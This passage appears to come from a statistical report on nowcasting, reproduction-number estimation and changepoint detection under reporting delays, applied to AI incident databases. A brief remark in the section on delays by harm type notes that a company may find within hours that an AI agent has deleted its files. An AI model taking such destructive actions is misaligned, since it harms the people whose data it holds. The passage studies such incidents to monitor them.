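Cori and colleagues estimate the instantaneous reproduction number, which is how many people an infected person would infect, on average, if today's conditions lasted. The cohort reproduction number is how many people each person infected on a given day actually goes on to infect, on average. Cori and colleagues liken the first to life expectancy and the second to life span. Statisticians can calculate life expectancy now from this year's death rates, but they will not know the actual life spans of this year's babies for about a century.

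The cohort number is an average of the instantaneous numbers over the following days, weighted by the generation interval:

cohort *R*(*t*) = Σ *w*(*s*) · *R*(*t* + *s*)

Suppose the authorities close crowded venues on day 11 and the instantaneous *R* for the invented disease drops from 2 to 0.8 that day. People infected on day 7 have finished transmitting by then, so their cohort number is 2. It is 1.64 for those infected on day 8, 1.04 for day 9 and 0.8 for day 10. Plotted by day of infection, the cohort number starts to fall three days before the closure.

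The gap can be much longer for a slow disease. In the 1972 smallpox outbreak in Kosovo, Cori and colleagues found that the cohort number peaked in the week ending on day 15 and the instantaneous number in the week ending on day 38. The patients who fell ill around day 15 caused the wave of cases around day 38.

To estimate the cohort number, Wallinga and Teunis (2004), in *Different Epidemic Curves for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, divide responsibility for each case among the earlier ones. The share of case *i* that they assign to case *j* is

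*p*(*i*, *j*) = *w*(*tᵢ* − *tⱼ*) / Σ *w*(*tᵢ* − *tₖ*)

where each *t* is the date on which that patient's symptoms began, and the sum runs over all the other cases *k*. For example, suppose somebody fell ill on day 4, and the only people who could have infected them fell ill on days 3 and 2. Using the invented disease's weights for the time between symptoms, 0.2 and 0.5, the first receives 2/7 of the new case and the second 5/7. Adding up all of a person's shares gives that person's estimated number of infections. Working with pairs makes the calculation manageable, since an outbreak of only 50 cases has almost 7 × 10⁸² possible networks of who infected whom.

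Wallinga and Teunis applied this method to the 2003 outbreaks of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. The epidemic curves looked very different, but in all four places each case caused about three others on average before the World Health Organization's first global alert on 12 March. After the alert, the average fell to about 0.7, although it was still 1.0 in Canada.

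The cohort number is less useful for tracking a current outbreak. People who fell ill yesterday have not yet caused most of the cases they will cause, so the unadjusted estimate falls at the end of the series even if every case is reported immediately. Gostic and colleagues therefore recommend Cori's method for estimates close to the present.

### How late reports create a false decline

Cori's method uses only past and present infections, but it still needs complete counts of them. Suppose that only 40% of infections on the latest day have been recorded, 70% of those from the day before and 90% of those from the day before that. The invented series then looks like this on the evening of day 8:

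| Day | Actual infections | Recorded so far | *R* from the recorded counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 90 | 1.51 |
| 6 | 110 | 99 | 1.36 |
| 7 | 134 | 94 | 1.08 |
| 8 | 163 | 65 | 0.68 |

Infections are growing by more than a fifth each day, but with the prior included, the estimate of *R* has fallen to 0.69 on day 8, with a 95% range from 0.53 to 0.87. Because the whole range is below 1, an official could seem justified in concluding that the outbreak was under control. A three-day window reduces the error but still gives too low an estimate, 1.01, with a range from 0.89 to 1.14.

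The estimate goes wrong because right truncation affects the latest day more than the earlier days in the denominator. Ignoring the prior,

estimated *R* = true *R* × (completeness of the latest day / average completeness of the earlier days)

where the average gives each earlier day the weight it has in total infectiousness. On day 8 the latest count is 40% complete and the earlier days average 88%, so the estimate is 40/88 of the true value.

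The simplest solution Gostic and colleagues mention is to leave out the last few days or mark them as unreliable. That prevents the false decline but leaves the analyst without a current estimate.

### Why moving the dates back is not enough

Counting cases by report date avoids truncation, but the counts describe transmission from some time ago. A common adjustment shifts the whole series back by the average delay. Gostic and colleagues consider this acceptable only if delays are short and fairly uniform and *R* is not changing quickly.

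For example, suppose infections drop from 90 to 30 a day on day 10, and a third of each day's infections are reported after one day, a third after two and a third after three. The second row of this table shows the result of moving every report back by two days, the average delay. The third row shows the average result of another common method, subtracting a randomly chosen delay from each report date.

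| | Day 7 | Day 8 | Day 9 | Day 10 | Day 11 | Day 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual infections | 90 | 90 | 90 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Reports moved back two days | 90 | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Random delays subtracted | 90 | 83 | 70 | 50 | 37 | 30 |

Both methods turn the sudden drop into a gradual decline that begins before infections fell. If a new rule took effect on day 10, an analyst might conclude that infections were already falling without it. Subtracting random delays is worse because the original delays have already spread the infections over several days, and the subtraction spreads them again. Moving the dates back also leaves the last two days blank.

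The problem would be much greater for AI incidents. The coding agent accident became public within about a week, while the wrongful arrest in Maryland took five years to enter the database, so no single shift could suit both.

Deconvolution recovers the original dates better. The analyst looks for the series of infections that, given the assumed delays, would best reproduce the observed reports. In simulations by Gostic and colleagues, deconvolution recovered the peaks and valleys in infections more accurately than either simpler method. However, the result can be wrong if the assumed delays are wrong, and its uncertainty is hard to calculate.

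### Correcting first, or estimating everything together

If the data include occurrence dates, an analyst can nowcast the counts and then estimate *R* from them. In the invented series, dividing the recorded counts by their completeness restores 110, 134 and 163 infections, and the estimate for day 8 returns to 1.50.

EpiEstim's 95% range, 1.28 to 1.74, is still too narrow because the method treats the nowcast of 163 infections as an observed count, when only 65 reports have arrived. The analyst can allow for this by including completeness in the model, so that the reports for day 8 have a mean of 0.4 · *R* · Λ. The estimate becomes (1 + 65) / (0.2 + 0.4 × 108.8) = 1.51, with a range from 1.17 to 1.90. Even this range assumes that the analyst knows completeness and the earlier infections exactly. Including those uncertainties in a two-step method means repeating the second step on many possible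 nowcasts, which can take a lot of computing time.

The assumptions behind a nowcast can also distort the estimate of *R*. Suppose the invented outbreak reaches 134 infections on day 7, and few reports have arrived for the next three days. With so little data, a nowcast based on a random walk stays at 134 for those days, and the renewal equation gives an *R* of 1.23, 1.06 and 1.00. The outbreak seems to level off only because the random walk carries the last count forward.

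A joint model avoids this by estimating infections, delays and *R* at the same time. The software package EpiNow2 fits such a model, using the renewal equation by default, according to its *Prior choice and specification guide*. The model links infections and *R* to the data through the delay from infection to report. By default, the prior for daily changes in the logarithm of *R* is a Gaussian process, which makes the changes on nearby days similar (*Model definition* gives the formula). The software then searches for combinations of *R* and past infections that fit the reports.

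Lison and colleagues compared a joint model of this kind with a two-step method in simulated epidemics. They ran two kinds of wave 50 times each. In the first, *R* began at 2 and later fell to 0.8. In the second, it rose from 1 to 1.4 before falling to 0.8. About 2% of infections led to a hospital report, on average nine days after symptoms began.

The joint model generally gave the best estimates of *R*. The two-step estimates drifted toward 1 near the present, so they were too low while the epidemic was growing and too high while it was shrinking. This bias came from the first step, which assumed steady counts, and it appeared even though the second step assumed that *R* would stay at its current level. Allowing for growth in the first step reduced the bias but did not quite eliminate it. When Lison and colleagues used EpiEstim for the second step, the estimates were less stable, overconfident,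 and available only for dates at least eight days in the past.

The joint model did worse at the peak of the wave. Few reports yet reflected the recent drop in *R*, so the model projected continued growth and overestimated the number of cases. Two weeks later, the joint and two-step case counts were almost equally accurate.

Lison and colleagues found similar differences in data on 25,831 COVID-19 hospitalisations in Switzerland. The reports contained so little information about *R* in the most recent week that estimates for that week depended mainly on the model's assumptions about how *R* changes. Joint estimation makes those assumptions consistent, but it cannot replace the missing reports.

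### Faster estimators

Joint models can be slow to fit. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski, 2026) reports that EpiNow2 can take an hour or more and sometimes fails to converge. The paper's alternative, ConvRt, uses the same equations but solves them in two steps. It first finds a smooth curve of infections that fits the reports, then keeps that curve fixed while it finds a smooth curve for *R*. Each step is fast because it estimates only one curve.

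ConvRt steadies its latest estimates by penalizing changes in *R* more heavily on days for which fewer reports are expected to have arrived. This extra penalty is set separately from overall smoothness, so an analyst can vary it to check whether a recent fall in *R* comes from the data or from the penalty. In a slow Bayesian model, one prior usually controls both, and each new check requires another long run.

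On six sets of simulated data, Goldwasser and colleagues found that ConvRt was at least as accurate as existing methods and its ranges at least as reliable. Its estimates for real influenza and COVID-19 data were similar to those of the leading methods. ConvRt allows for the delay between infection and report, but it does not correct for recent counts that may still be incomplete because more reports are coming in. An analyst would have to correct those counts first.

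Xu, He and Zhang (2025), in *Improved estimation of the effective reproduction number with heterogeneous transmission rates*, use a filter, a method that updates the estimate each day as new data arrive. They treat the estimates for earlier days as known, so only today's *R* is left to find. The expected number of reports today is

*d*(0) · *R*(*t*) · Λ(*t*) + Δ

where *d*(0) is the share of infections reported on the same day and Δ is the expected number of reports about earlier infections. In simulations, this gave smaller errors than a filter that ignored delays. It has an obvious limit when same-day reporting is rare. If *d*(0) is 1%, even doubling *R* adds few reports today, and the estimate stays close to yesterday's.

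### When a constant share of infections is never recorded

Surprisingly, infections that nobody ever records need not bias *R*. Suppose that ascertainment is a constant share *ρ*, so that the recorded count is *C*(*t*) = *ρ* · *I*(*t*) on average. The ratio then becomes

*C*(*t*) / Σ *w*(*s*) · *C*(*t* − *s*) = *ρ* · *I*(*t*) / (*ρ* · Σ *w*(*s*) · *I*(*t* − *s*)) = *I*(*t*) / Σ *w*(*s*) · *I*(*t* − *s*)

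The share *ρ* appears in every term of the numerator and denominator, so it cancels. Fraser gives the example of polio, where only about one infection in 200 leads to disease. Researchers could still use an early version of this method to study its transmission in India.

The same algebra does not give the number of infections, *C*(*t*)/*ρ*, because that depends on *ρ*, the fraction of infections that are counted as cases. Ten polio cases represent about 2,000 infections if one infection in 200 causes disease, but 1,000 if one in 100 does. The estimate of *R* is the same either way. An AI incident rate is a level, like the number of infections, so estimating it also requires knowing the fraction of incidents that are reported.

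Missing infections also makes the estimate of *R* less precise. If health officials recorded only a tenth of the 407 infections in the invented three-day window, the relative error would rise from 5% to about 15%. Gostic and colleagues warn that standard methods understate the uncertainty because they assume that every infection is recorded.

Changes in ascertainment do not cancel, so they bias the estimate of *R*. Suppose the invented disease causes a steady 100 infections a day and wider testing raises ascertainment overnight from 10% to 15%. The recorded count jumps from 10 to 15, and the estimate of *R* jumps from 1 to 1.5. The estimate falls to 1.36 the next day and 1.11 the day after, then returns to 1 once all the relevant earlier counts were recorded under the wider testing. A slow, steady rise in ascertainment produces a smaller error that lasts as long as the rise continues. Lison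 and colleagues note that real data can contain both kinds of change.

### Separating how events arise from how people report them

Joint models have two layers. The first describes how many events to expect each day. For infections, this is the renewal equation:

*λ*(*t*) = *R*(*t*) · Σ *w*(*s*) · *I*(*t* − *s*)

The second layer describes how those events enter the data. If a share *ρ* is eventually recorded and a share *p*(*d*) of those reports arrives after *d* days, then

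expected reports about day *t* with delay *d* = *λ*(*t*) · *ρ* · *p*(*d*)

Only the first layer assumes that one event causes another. An analyst can replace that layer and still use the second to correct for late reports. For example, ConvRt's first step works without the renewal equation because it assumes only that infections follow a smooth curve.

For AI incidents, the first layer could be a random walk, which does not assume that incidents spread, or a steady background rate plus a term for incidents triggered by earlier ones.

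The choice of first layer still affects the nowcast, especially when few reports have arrived. Before any reports about day 8 of the invented outbreak come in, the renewal equation with *R* at 1.5 predicts 163 infections for that day, while a random walk predicts 134, the same as on day 7. As reports arrive, the two estimates move closer together.

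## How can an abrupt change in the rate be detected while reports are still arriving?

The random walks and smooth curves in the last two sections suit rates that change gradually. A rate can also jump, for example when a new image generator suddenly makes a type of fraud easy. Statisticians call the moment of such a jump a changepoint and have developed separate tests for it. Most of these tests assume complete counts, so an analyst who wants to detect a jump before all the reports arrive has to adapt them.

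### Why smoothing hides a sudden shift

Suppose that incidents run at 50 a month until June and at 100 a month from July, and that every incident is reported immediately. The average of the latest three months is 67 in July and 83 in August, and it reaches 100 only in September. If the window is centred on each month instead, the average starts to rise in June, before the rate has changed, and the analyst must wait for August's count to calculate July's value.

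EpiEstim's estimate of the reproduction number *R* lags behind changes in the same way because it uses a trailing window. Six days after a change, a seven-day window still includes one day from before the change.

A shorter window reacts faster but is noisier. Changepoint methods pool all the data since the last change, instead of using a fixed window, and check for another change.

### The cumulative-sum test

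The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up evidence month by month. Suppose the old rate is *μ* incidents a month and the analyst is watching for a doubling. For a month with *y* incidents, the evidence is the natural logarithm of the probability of that count at the new rate divided by its probability at the old rate. With the Poisson formula, the factorials cancel and leave

evidence = *y* · ln 2 − *μ* = 0.693*y* − *μ*

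The running total is

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + 0.693 · *y*(*t*) − *μ*)

and the test raises an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. The total never falls below zero, because otherwise a long quiet period would build up a deficit that a later increase would have to overcome first.

*Advances in Count Time Series Monitoring for Public Health Surveillance* (Salmon, 2016) describes a version in which the expected count varies with the seasons. For weekly German reports of a rare type of salmonella, a threshold of 4 kept the chance of a false alarm within a year below 10%. At that threshold, the evidence is about 55 to 1 (*e*⁴) in favour of a doubling. If the model is right, false alarms are at least 55 periods apart on average, which is more than four years for monthly counts. But someone watching 20 categories of incident separately could still get a false alarm about every three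 months.

The analyst has to choose in advance what size of shift to test for. If incidents rise by only 50%, a test designed to detect a doubling gains average monthly evidence of 0.693 × 1.5*μ* − *μ*, or 0.04*μ*. A test designed for a 50% increase would gain 0.108*μ*. The analyst can also estimate the size as reports arrive, but Salmon warns that this takes much more computing.

### Bayesian online changepoint detection

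Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, don't fix the new rate in advance. They calculate a probability for every possible run length, the time since the last changepoint. When a new count arrives, the algorithm takes four steps:

1. For each possible run, it calculates how probable the new count is, given the earlier counts in that run.
2. It multiplies this by the run's previous probability and by the chance that the run continues. The result is the weight of a run one month longer.
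3. It adds up the corresponding weights for runs that end now. This is the weight of a run length of zero.
4. It divides all the weights by their total, so that they become probabilities.

The analyst has to choose the hazard, which is the chance that a run ends. Adams and MacKay assumed one changepoint every 1,000 weeks on average for coal-mining explosions that killed ten or more men between 1851 and 1962. They used Poisson counts with a gamma prior, as EpiEstim does for *R*. If the prior has shape *a* and rate *b*, then after *n* incidents in *m* months the gamma distribution has shape *a* + *n* and rate *b* + *m*, so the algorithm only has to store two numbers for each run.

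In this invented series, the database has recorded 96 incidents over 24 months, an average of four a month, and the rate then roughly doubles. The Bayesian column is based on a 2% chance of a change each month and the prior from the earlier *R* example (*a* = 1, *b* = 0.2).

| Month after the change | Incidents | CUSUM total | Probability that the rate has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.2 | 4% |
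| 2 | 8 | 3.8 | 13% |
| 3 | 8 | 5.3 | 30% |
| 4 | 8 | 6.9 | 53% |

The CUSUM passes its threshold of 4 in the third month. The Bayesian method is slower to indicate a change because it must estimate the new rate from the same few counts and starts with a low probability of a change. However, it can also detect falls in the rate and increases of other sizes.

Both methods work in real time, but Adams and MacKay's algorithm processes each count only once, and late reports keep changing the counts of past months. An analyst can account for these changes by rerunning the algorithm from the oldest month that is still incomplete. A month with completeness *q* then adds *q* instead of 1 to the gamma distribution's rate parameter.

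### PELT and changes found in hindsight

Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, start from a series that is already finished. Their method, PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), divides it into segments, each with its own constant rate. A segment's cost measures how badly a constant rate fits it, usually as twice the negative log-likelihood. More segments always fit better, so each extra changepoint adds a penalty *β*. The lowest total cost for the first *s* months is

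*F*(*s*) = min over *t* < *s* of [*F*(*t*) + cost of months *t* + 1 to *s* + *β*]

Here *t* is the last month before the final segment. The algorithm works forward through the series, using the best solutions for shorter stretches to find those for longer ones. It drops any *t* for which *F*(*t*) plus the cost of months *t* + 1 to *s* is at least *F*(*s*), since that *t* can never again be the best last changepoint. This pruning makes PELT fast on long series without changing the answer. An older method, binary segmentation, is usually even faster, but it splits the series one changepoint at a time and can miss the best division.

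Splitting the invented 28-month series after month 24 reduces the misfit by 11.3. If each changepoint counts as two extra parameters, its date and the new rate, a common penalty is 2 ln 28, or 6.7. This is less than the reduction in misfit, so the split is worthwhile.

*Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) places PELT among methods for finished series. An analyst can rerun it every month, but the penalty does not control how often repeated runs produce a false alarm. Incomplete counts are a bigger problem. In the first invented example, 100 incidents occurred every month, but the monthly counts reported by 30 June were 100, 100, 100, 90, 70 and 40. Treating June alone as a separate segment would lower the cost by 32, against a penalty of 3.6, so PELT would find a sharp fall even though the rate had not changed.

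### Tests that allow for late reports

Some health agencies deal with late reports by looking further back. Ohio's COVID-19 alert system checked for at least five consecutive days of rising cases within the last three weeks, according to *A Bayesian spatio-temporal nowcasting model for public health decision-making and surveillance* (2021). This window was meant to limit the effect of delays, since an earlier rise still counted even if cases appeared to fall in the most recent days. But the system could miss a rise that had only just begun.

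*Bayesian outbreak detection in the presence of reporting delays* (Salmon, Schumacher and colleagues, 2015) instead lowers the alarm threshold for recent weeks. Its model combines each week's expected final count, based on trend and season, with the share of reports that arrives after each delay. It then predicts how many reports should have arrived by now if there is no outbreak, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. It raises an alarm if the actual number exceeds the 95th percentile of that prediction.

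Suppose an analyst expects 50 incidents a month and expects 40% of them to be in the database when the month ends. The analyst then predicts 20 reports, and with simple Poisson variation the alarm threshold is about 28. If incidents double, 40 reports arrive and set off the alarm. A test that ignored the delay would have a threshold of about 62 and miss the increase.

An analyst could also nowcast the count and compare it with the ordinary threshold. Salmon prefers to adjust the threshold because this puts all the uncertainty on one side of the comparison and means epidemiologists do not have to investigate cases that exist only as estimates.

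In 420 simulated series with outbreaks, the median time from the start of an outbreak to the first alarm was one week with the adjustment and two weeks without it. This advantage disappeared after about three weeks, when roughly 76% of cases had been reported. In simulations without outbreaks, the average false alarm rate stayed within the intended 5%.

The results were less encouraging for a real outbreak of salmonella, caused by contaminated mung bean sprouts in Germany in autumn 2011. By week 45, the national database had records of only 34 of the 63 people who had fallen ill in week 43. Even so, the adjusted and unadjusted methods would all have raised their first alarm in week 44, because so many cases were reported that week that the delay made no difference. The adjustment is most useful for increases too small to stand out immediately.

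Adding up evidence over time also helps to detect small increases. Struchen, Vial and Andersson (2017), in *Value of evidence from syndromic surveillance with cumulative evidence*, added simulated outbreaks to a model of cattle deaths in Switzerland. One method compared each day's count with a threshold, as Salmon's does, while the other combined evidence from the past 30 days. Both allowed for delays and used thresholds that gave no false alarm in a typical year. For the smaller outbreaks, the daily threshold detected 52%, with a median detection time of 23.5 days. The method that combined evidence detected 92%, with a median of 7.5 days, compared with 7 days when there were no delays.

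That comparison somewhat favours the second method, because it was given an accurate description of the outbreaks to be detected. When Struchen and colleagues configured it for large, steep outbreaks, it missed more of the small ones. Noufaily, Farrington and Garthwaite (2016), in *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks from laboratory data with reporting delays*, also found that a test designed for late reports can outperform the ad hoc methods in use.

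### How long does a doubling take to detect?

After a doubling, the average count is 2*μ*, so the CUSUM gains on average

0.693 × 2*μ* − *μ* = 0.386*μ*

a month. The evidence is proportional to the old rate, which makes small series slow. If only a share *q* of a month's reports has arrived, the expected counts before and after the doubling both shrink by that share, and the evidence falls to 0.386*qμ*. To use it, the analyst replaces *μ* with *qμ* in the test and recalculates recent months as reports come in.

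The next table compares a series of 50 incidents a month, about the rate at which the AI Incident Database has recently added records, with a single category of 4 a month. Reports arrive with the same delays used earlier, so 40% of a month's incidents are in the database at the end of that month, 70% a month later, 90% after two months and 100% after three.

| Months since the doubling | Old rate 50, no delay | Old rate 50, late reports | Old rate 4, no delay | Old rate 4, late reports |
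|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **19.3** | **7.7** | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 38.6 | 21.2 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 57.9 | 38.6 | **4.6** | 3.1 |
| 4 | 77.3 | 57.9 | 6.2 | **4.6** |

Bold marks the first month in which the average evidence passes the threshold of 4. The large series passes it within a month, even with late reports. The small series takes three months without delays and four with them.

These are averages, and individual results vary a good deal by chance. The large series with late reports has about an 80% chance of an alarm in the first month. The small series without delays has an 11% chance of an alarm by the end of the first month, 37% by the end of the second and 59% by the end of the third.

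The small series needs an extra month because the average delay in this example is one month. Once a doubling has lasted longer than the longest delay, the missing reports always reduce the evidence by the amount that would build up over a period as long as the average delay. If reports took six months on average, a doubling in a small category would take about six months longer to detect.

Failing to correct for the delay slows detection more. In the large series, the first doubled month would show 40 reports against the 50 expected without a doubling, so the evidence would point away from a doubling. The evidence favours a doubling on average only when the share of reports that have arrived, *q*, exceeds 72%, because 0.693 × 2*q* has to be greater than 1. With this reporting pattern, that takes until two months after the month ends.

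Bunching slows detection further. If incidents arrive in independent bunches of four, each bunch carries only as much evidence as a single incident would. Without delays, the evidence then grows by 4.8 a month in the large series, which is still enough on average for an alarm in the first month. In the small series it grows by 0.39 a month, and an alarm takes about ten months.

### Sudden changes in the reproduction number

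Some methods for estimating *R* allow it to jump. The simplest assumes that *R* is constant within blocks of time and can change freely between them. *A renewal-equation approach to estimating Rt and infectious disease case counts* does this while also modelling late reports, but the analyst has to fix the blocks in advance. If *R* changes within a block, the estimate will be an average of the old and new values. Parag and Donnelly (2020), in *Using information theory to optimise epidemic models for real-time prediction and estimation*, warn that the results are highly sensitive to the choice of blocks.

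*Bayesian changepoint detection for epidemic models* (Johnson and Pedersen, 2025) also estimates the dates of the changes. Its model divides the population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people, and the transmission rate jumps at unknown times. As each day's data arrive, the method updates the probabilities of the change dates and of the rates between them. The analyst sets only a maximum number of changes. On British COVID-19 data, the method detected changes related to public health measures and to the arrival of the Omicron variant. But it treats the daily numbers in each group as observed, so an analyst would have to correct for late reports before using it.

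The choice is harder near the present. Goldwasser (2026) notes in *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* that methods that ignore the delay from infection to report are biased, especially around interventions. ConvRt accounts for this delay, but its extra penalty on recent changes in the reproduction number, *R*, makes a recent jump harder to detect.

Even perfect reporting would leave some delay. *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time* (Parag and Donnelly, 2022) shows that nobody can reliably detect *R* rising above 1 again without waiting for roughly one generation of infections. A fall below 1 may be detectable 5 to 10 times faster, mainly because authorities usually impose controls when infections are high, while a resurgence starts from few cases. When a Poisson series starts at the same rate, a halving is harder to detect than a doubling, because it supplies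 only 0.153*μ* of evidence a month, less than half as much.

### When reporting changes instead of the rate

Like nowcasts, delay-aware tests can fail when reporting delays change. Salmon assumed stable delays, which was reasonable for the German salmonella data until March 2013, when a new law required daily reporting. *Modelling reporting delays for outbreak detection in infectious disease data* (Noufaily, Ghebremichael-Weldeselassie and Enki, 2015) found that delays typically varied strongly over time. An outbreak can shorten delays by making doctors and patients more alert, according to *A modelling approach for correcting reporting delays in disease surveillance data*. It can also lengthen them, as happened in Saxony's overwhelmed hospitals.

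For an incident database, the equivalent is a change in how editors work. Suppose 50 incidents happen every month, and their reports arrive over successive months in the usual shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The table shows what the database might gain in July if the month is ordinary, and in three cases where it is not.

| Incidents entered in July | Ordinary month | Incidents double in July | Editors clear the backlog | Editors add 50 old cases |
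|---|---|---|---|---|
| From July | 20 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| From June | 15 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| From May | 10 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| From April | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| From earlier months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 70 | 100 | 100 |

A CUSUM on incident totals by entry date gives the wrong result in all three unusual months. It gains 19.3, far above the threshold of 4, when editors clear the backlog or add old cases, even though the incident rate has not changed. When incidents double, its evidence is −1.5 because most of the new incidents have not been reported yet.

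Counting incidents by occurrence date and allowing for incomplete reporting solves part of the problem. The test then compares July's incidents with an expected 20. It detects the real doubling, with evidence of 7.7, and the old cases no longer affect it if their dates are right. But clearing the backlog still causes a false alarm, with evidence of 14.7.

The analyst can catch that false alarm by checking the other recent months. A doubling that began in July does not increase the number of reports about April, May and June. In the table, there are 30 such reports both in the ordinary month and when incidents double, but 50 when editors clear the backlog. In the reporting triangle, a real change raises the counts in the rows from its starting month onward, while a burst of data entry raises them along one diagonal.

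In July, it is impossible to tell whether incidents have doubled or editors have started entering new incidents twice as fast while processing older ones at the usual pace. In either case, the database would gain 40 incidents from July, 15 from June, 10 from May and 5 from April. The expected number of same-month reports is the incident rate multiplied by the share of incidents reported in the month they occur, so doubling either one doubles the expected number.

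The analyst can easily tell from the August data whether incidents doubled or editors only became faster. About 30 more reports about July should arrive in August if incidents doubled, but at most 10 if editors only became faster. In a category with 4 incidents a month, the corresponding averages are 2.4 and 0.8, which are too close to tell apart without several more months of data.

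## How late are reports of AI incidents?

In the invented examples so far, every report arrived within three months. Real reports of AI incidents can take years, and the delay builds up in stages. Somebody has to notice the event, connect it with an AI system and make it public, and then an editor has to add it to a database. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has no field for when a victim or developer first noticed an event, so the evidence for each stage comes from a different source.

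### From the event to the first report

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* measures the time from incident to report for two kinds of incident in the AIID. For 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, the mean delay was 170 days. For deepfakes after 2021, the mean was 17 days and the median was 1 day. These figures exclude the wait for an editor after a report is published.

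The paper describes the vehicle delays with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. This fitted better than two common alternatives, the exponential and Weibull distributions. The natural logarithm of the delay in days has a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 2.59, so

share published within *d* days = Φ((ln *d* − 2.84) / 2.59)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. For 180 days, ln *d* is 5.19, *z* is 0.91 and Φ is 0.82. About 18% of incidents therefore have no published report six months after they happened.

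| Time since the incident | Published | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 14% | 86% |
| 1 week | 36% | 64% |
| 30 days | 59% | 41% |
| 90 days | 74% | 26% |
| 180 days | 82% | 18% |
| 1 year | 88% | 12% |
| 2 years | 93% | 7% |
| 5 years | 96% | 4% |

Half of the reports appear within 17 days (*e*^2.84) of the incident, but about one in eight takes more than a year. If incidents happen evenly through a month, about 44% of them have a published report by the end of the month.

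The mean is a poor summary of delays like these. The fitted curve has a mean of *e*^(2.84 + 2.59²/2), or 490 days, nearly three times the observed 170. One reason is that the researchers dropped impossible negative delays and those of more than five years. Under the curve, only 3.6% of delays are that long, but they account for 78% of the mean. Without them, the curve's mean is 110 days, well below the observed mean.

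A more serious mismatch is between the paper's six-month correction window and its fitted curve. The paper corrects vehicle counts for only the latest six months because it puts the 95th percentile of the observed delays at six months. On the fitted curve, the 95th percentile is 3.3 years, or 20 months if delays over five years are left out. The six-month figure is also hard to reconcile with a mean of 170 days. Even if the slowest 5% of reports all took the full five years, the other 95% would have to average 83 days, although the fitted median is 17. An analyst who trusts the curve should expect a month that is six months old to gain many more incidents. But the curve is based on at most 75 incidents, and only about 14 of those (18%) would be in the tail, so the tail's shape is quite uncertain.

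Deepfake reports seem to arrive much faster. The paper finds that 97.7% of them appear within four months, compared with 77% on the vehicle curve. Before 2019, the delays were often several years because people discovered the incidents in retrospect.

The deepfake figures probably make reporting look faster than it is. Some incidents may have the substitute dates described earlier, which can make a delay look like zero. The delays are also right truncated, and more than a third of the deepfake incidents are from the final eight months of the data, February to September 2025.

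### From the first report to the database

The wait for an editor is harder to measure, but the AIID's quarterly roundups allow a rough estimate. Atherton lists all 148 records added to the database between May and July 2026, and 144 of them have an incident date.

| Incident date | Records added from May to July 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2026 | 56 | 39% |
| February to April 2026 | 28 | 19% |
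| November 2025 to January 2026 | 17 | 12% |
| May to October 2025 | 24 | 17% |
| Before May 2025 | 19 | 13% |

The 19 oldest incidents were all entered more than a year after they happened. The median incident date is 23 or 24 March 2026, so the median delay from incident to entry was between five weeks and just over four months. The roundup doesn't give each record's entry date, which would narrow that range.

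Grouping records by when they entered the database avoids right truncation, because each record's full delay is already known. But this grouping has its own bias. Delays look short if incidents are becoming more common, because recent ones make up more of each batch, and long if editors spend the quarter on old cases.

The delay also varies by the type of harm. This table uses some of Atherton's categories and leaves out undated records.

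| Type of incident | Records with a date | From May to July 2026 | From 2025 or earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| Political influence | 25 | 12 | 7 |
| Scams and impersonation | 26 | 11 | 11 |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 19 | 6 | 11 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Chatbots and self-harm or violence | 11 | 1 | 9 |

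Most of the incidents with AI agents were only weeks old, while nine of the eleven chatbot cases dated from 2025 or earlier. Part of the difference is that some harms take longer to discover. A company may see within hours that an agent has deleted its files, but a family may need months to find and understand a dead relative's conversations with a chatbot. The editors' choice of incidents also contributed, since Atherton says the batch includes a concentration of chatbot harms that the press had already reported. There are too few incidents to tell how much each cause contributed.

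The same batch contains fifteen Kosovo records, which an editor found by working backwards through the local press. Nine of them date from 30 April to 30 May 2026, shortly before the election of 7 June, and were fairly recent when added. The other six date from August to December 2025 and include three of the five incidents that the whole batch added for December.

In a similar project the previous quarter, Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans for incidents that the AIID had missed. Between February and April 2026, he added Croatian deepfakes from 2023 and from August, September and October 2024. Even the most recent of them was added at least 15 months later. Deepfakes have a median delay to publication of one day, so most of the delay may well have come after the first report.

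The nowcasting methods described earlier assume that a month's count fills up as time passes, but a newspaper story from Kosovo enters the database when an editor reads the Kosovo press, however long that takes. An analyst who estimated delays before the search would expect almost no more reports about the previous autumn, while one who estimated them just afterwards would expect similar late additions in every later quarter and would overestimate recent counts if no such search followed.

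Editorial work may also explain much of the recent growth in the database. According to Atherton, it gained 108 records between November 2025 and January 2026, 109 in the next three months and 148 in the three after that. The last figure is 36% higher than the one before it, but would be 22% higher without the fifteen Kosovo records.

Approximate incident dates add further error. Of the 144 dated records, 18 are dated the first of a month, when chance alone would produce about five. Two of these are dated 1 January 2020. The editors probably used the first of the month when they knew only the month or the year. An error of two weeks matters a great deal when the median delay is supposed to be one day, though it hardly affects the delay for a wrongful arrest that took five years to enter the database.

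Atherton and McGregor suggest a standard note that gives the incident date and the date an editor created the record. The note is optional, and they recommend it only where it helps explain a gap, so an analyst who relied on these notes would see mainly the long delays.

The OECD (2025) builds its monitor automatically from news articles, so incidents enter it with little or no delay after publication. That removes the effect of editors' projects, but an event that stays secret for three months still enters three months late.

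### Before anyone notices

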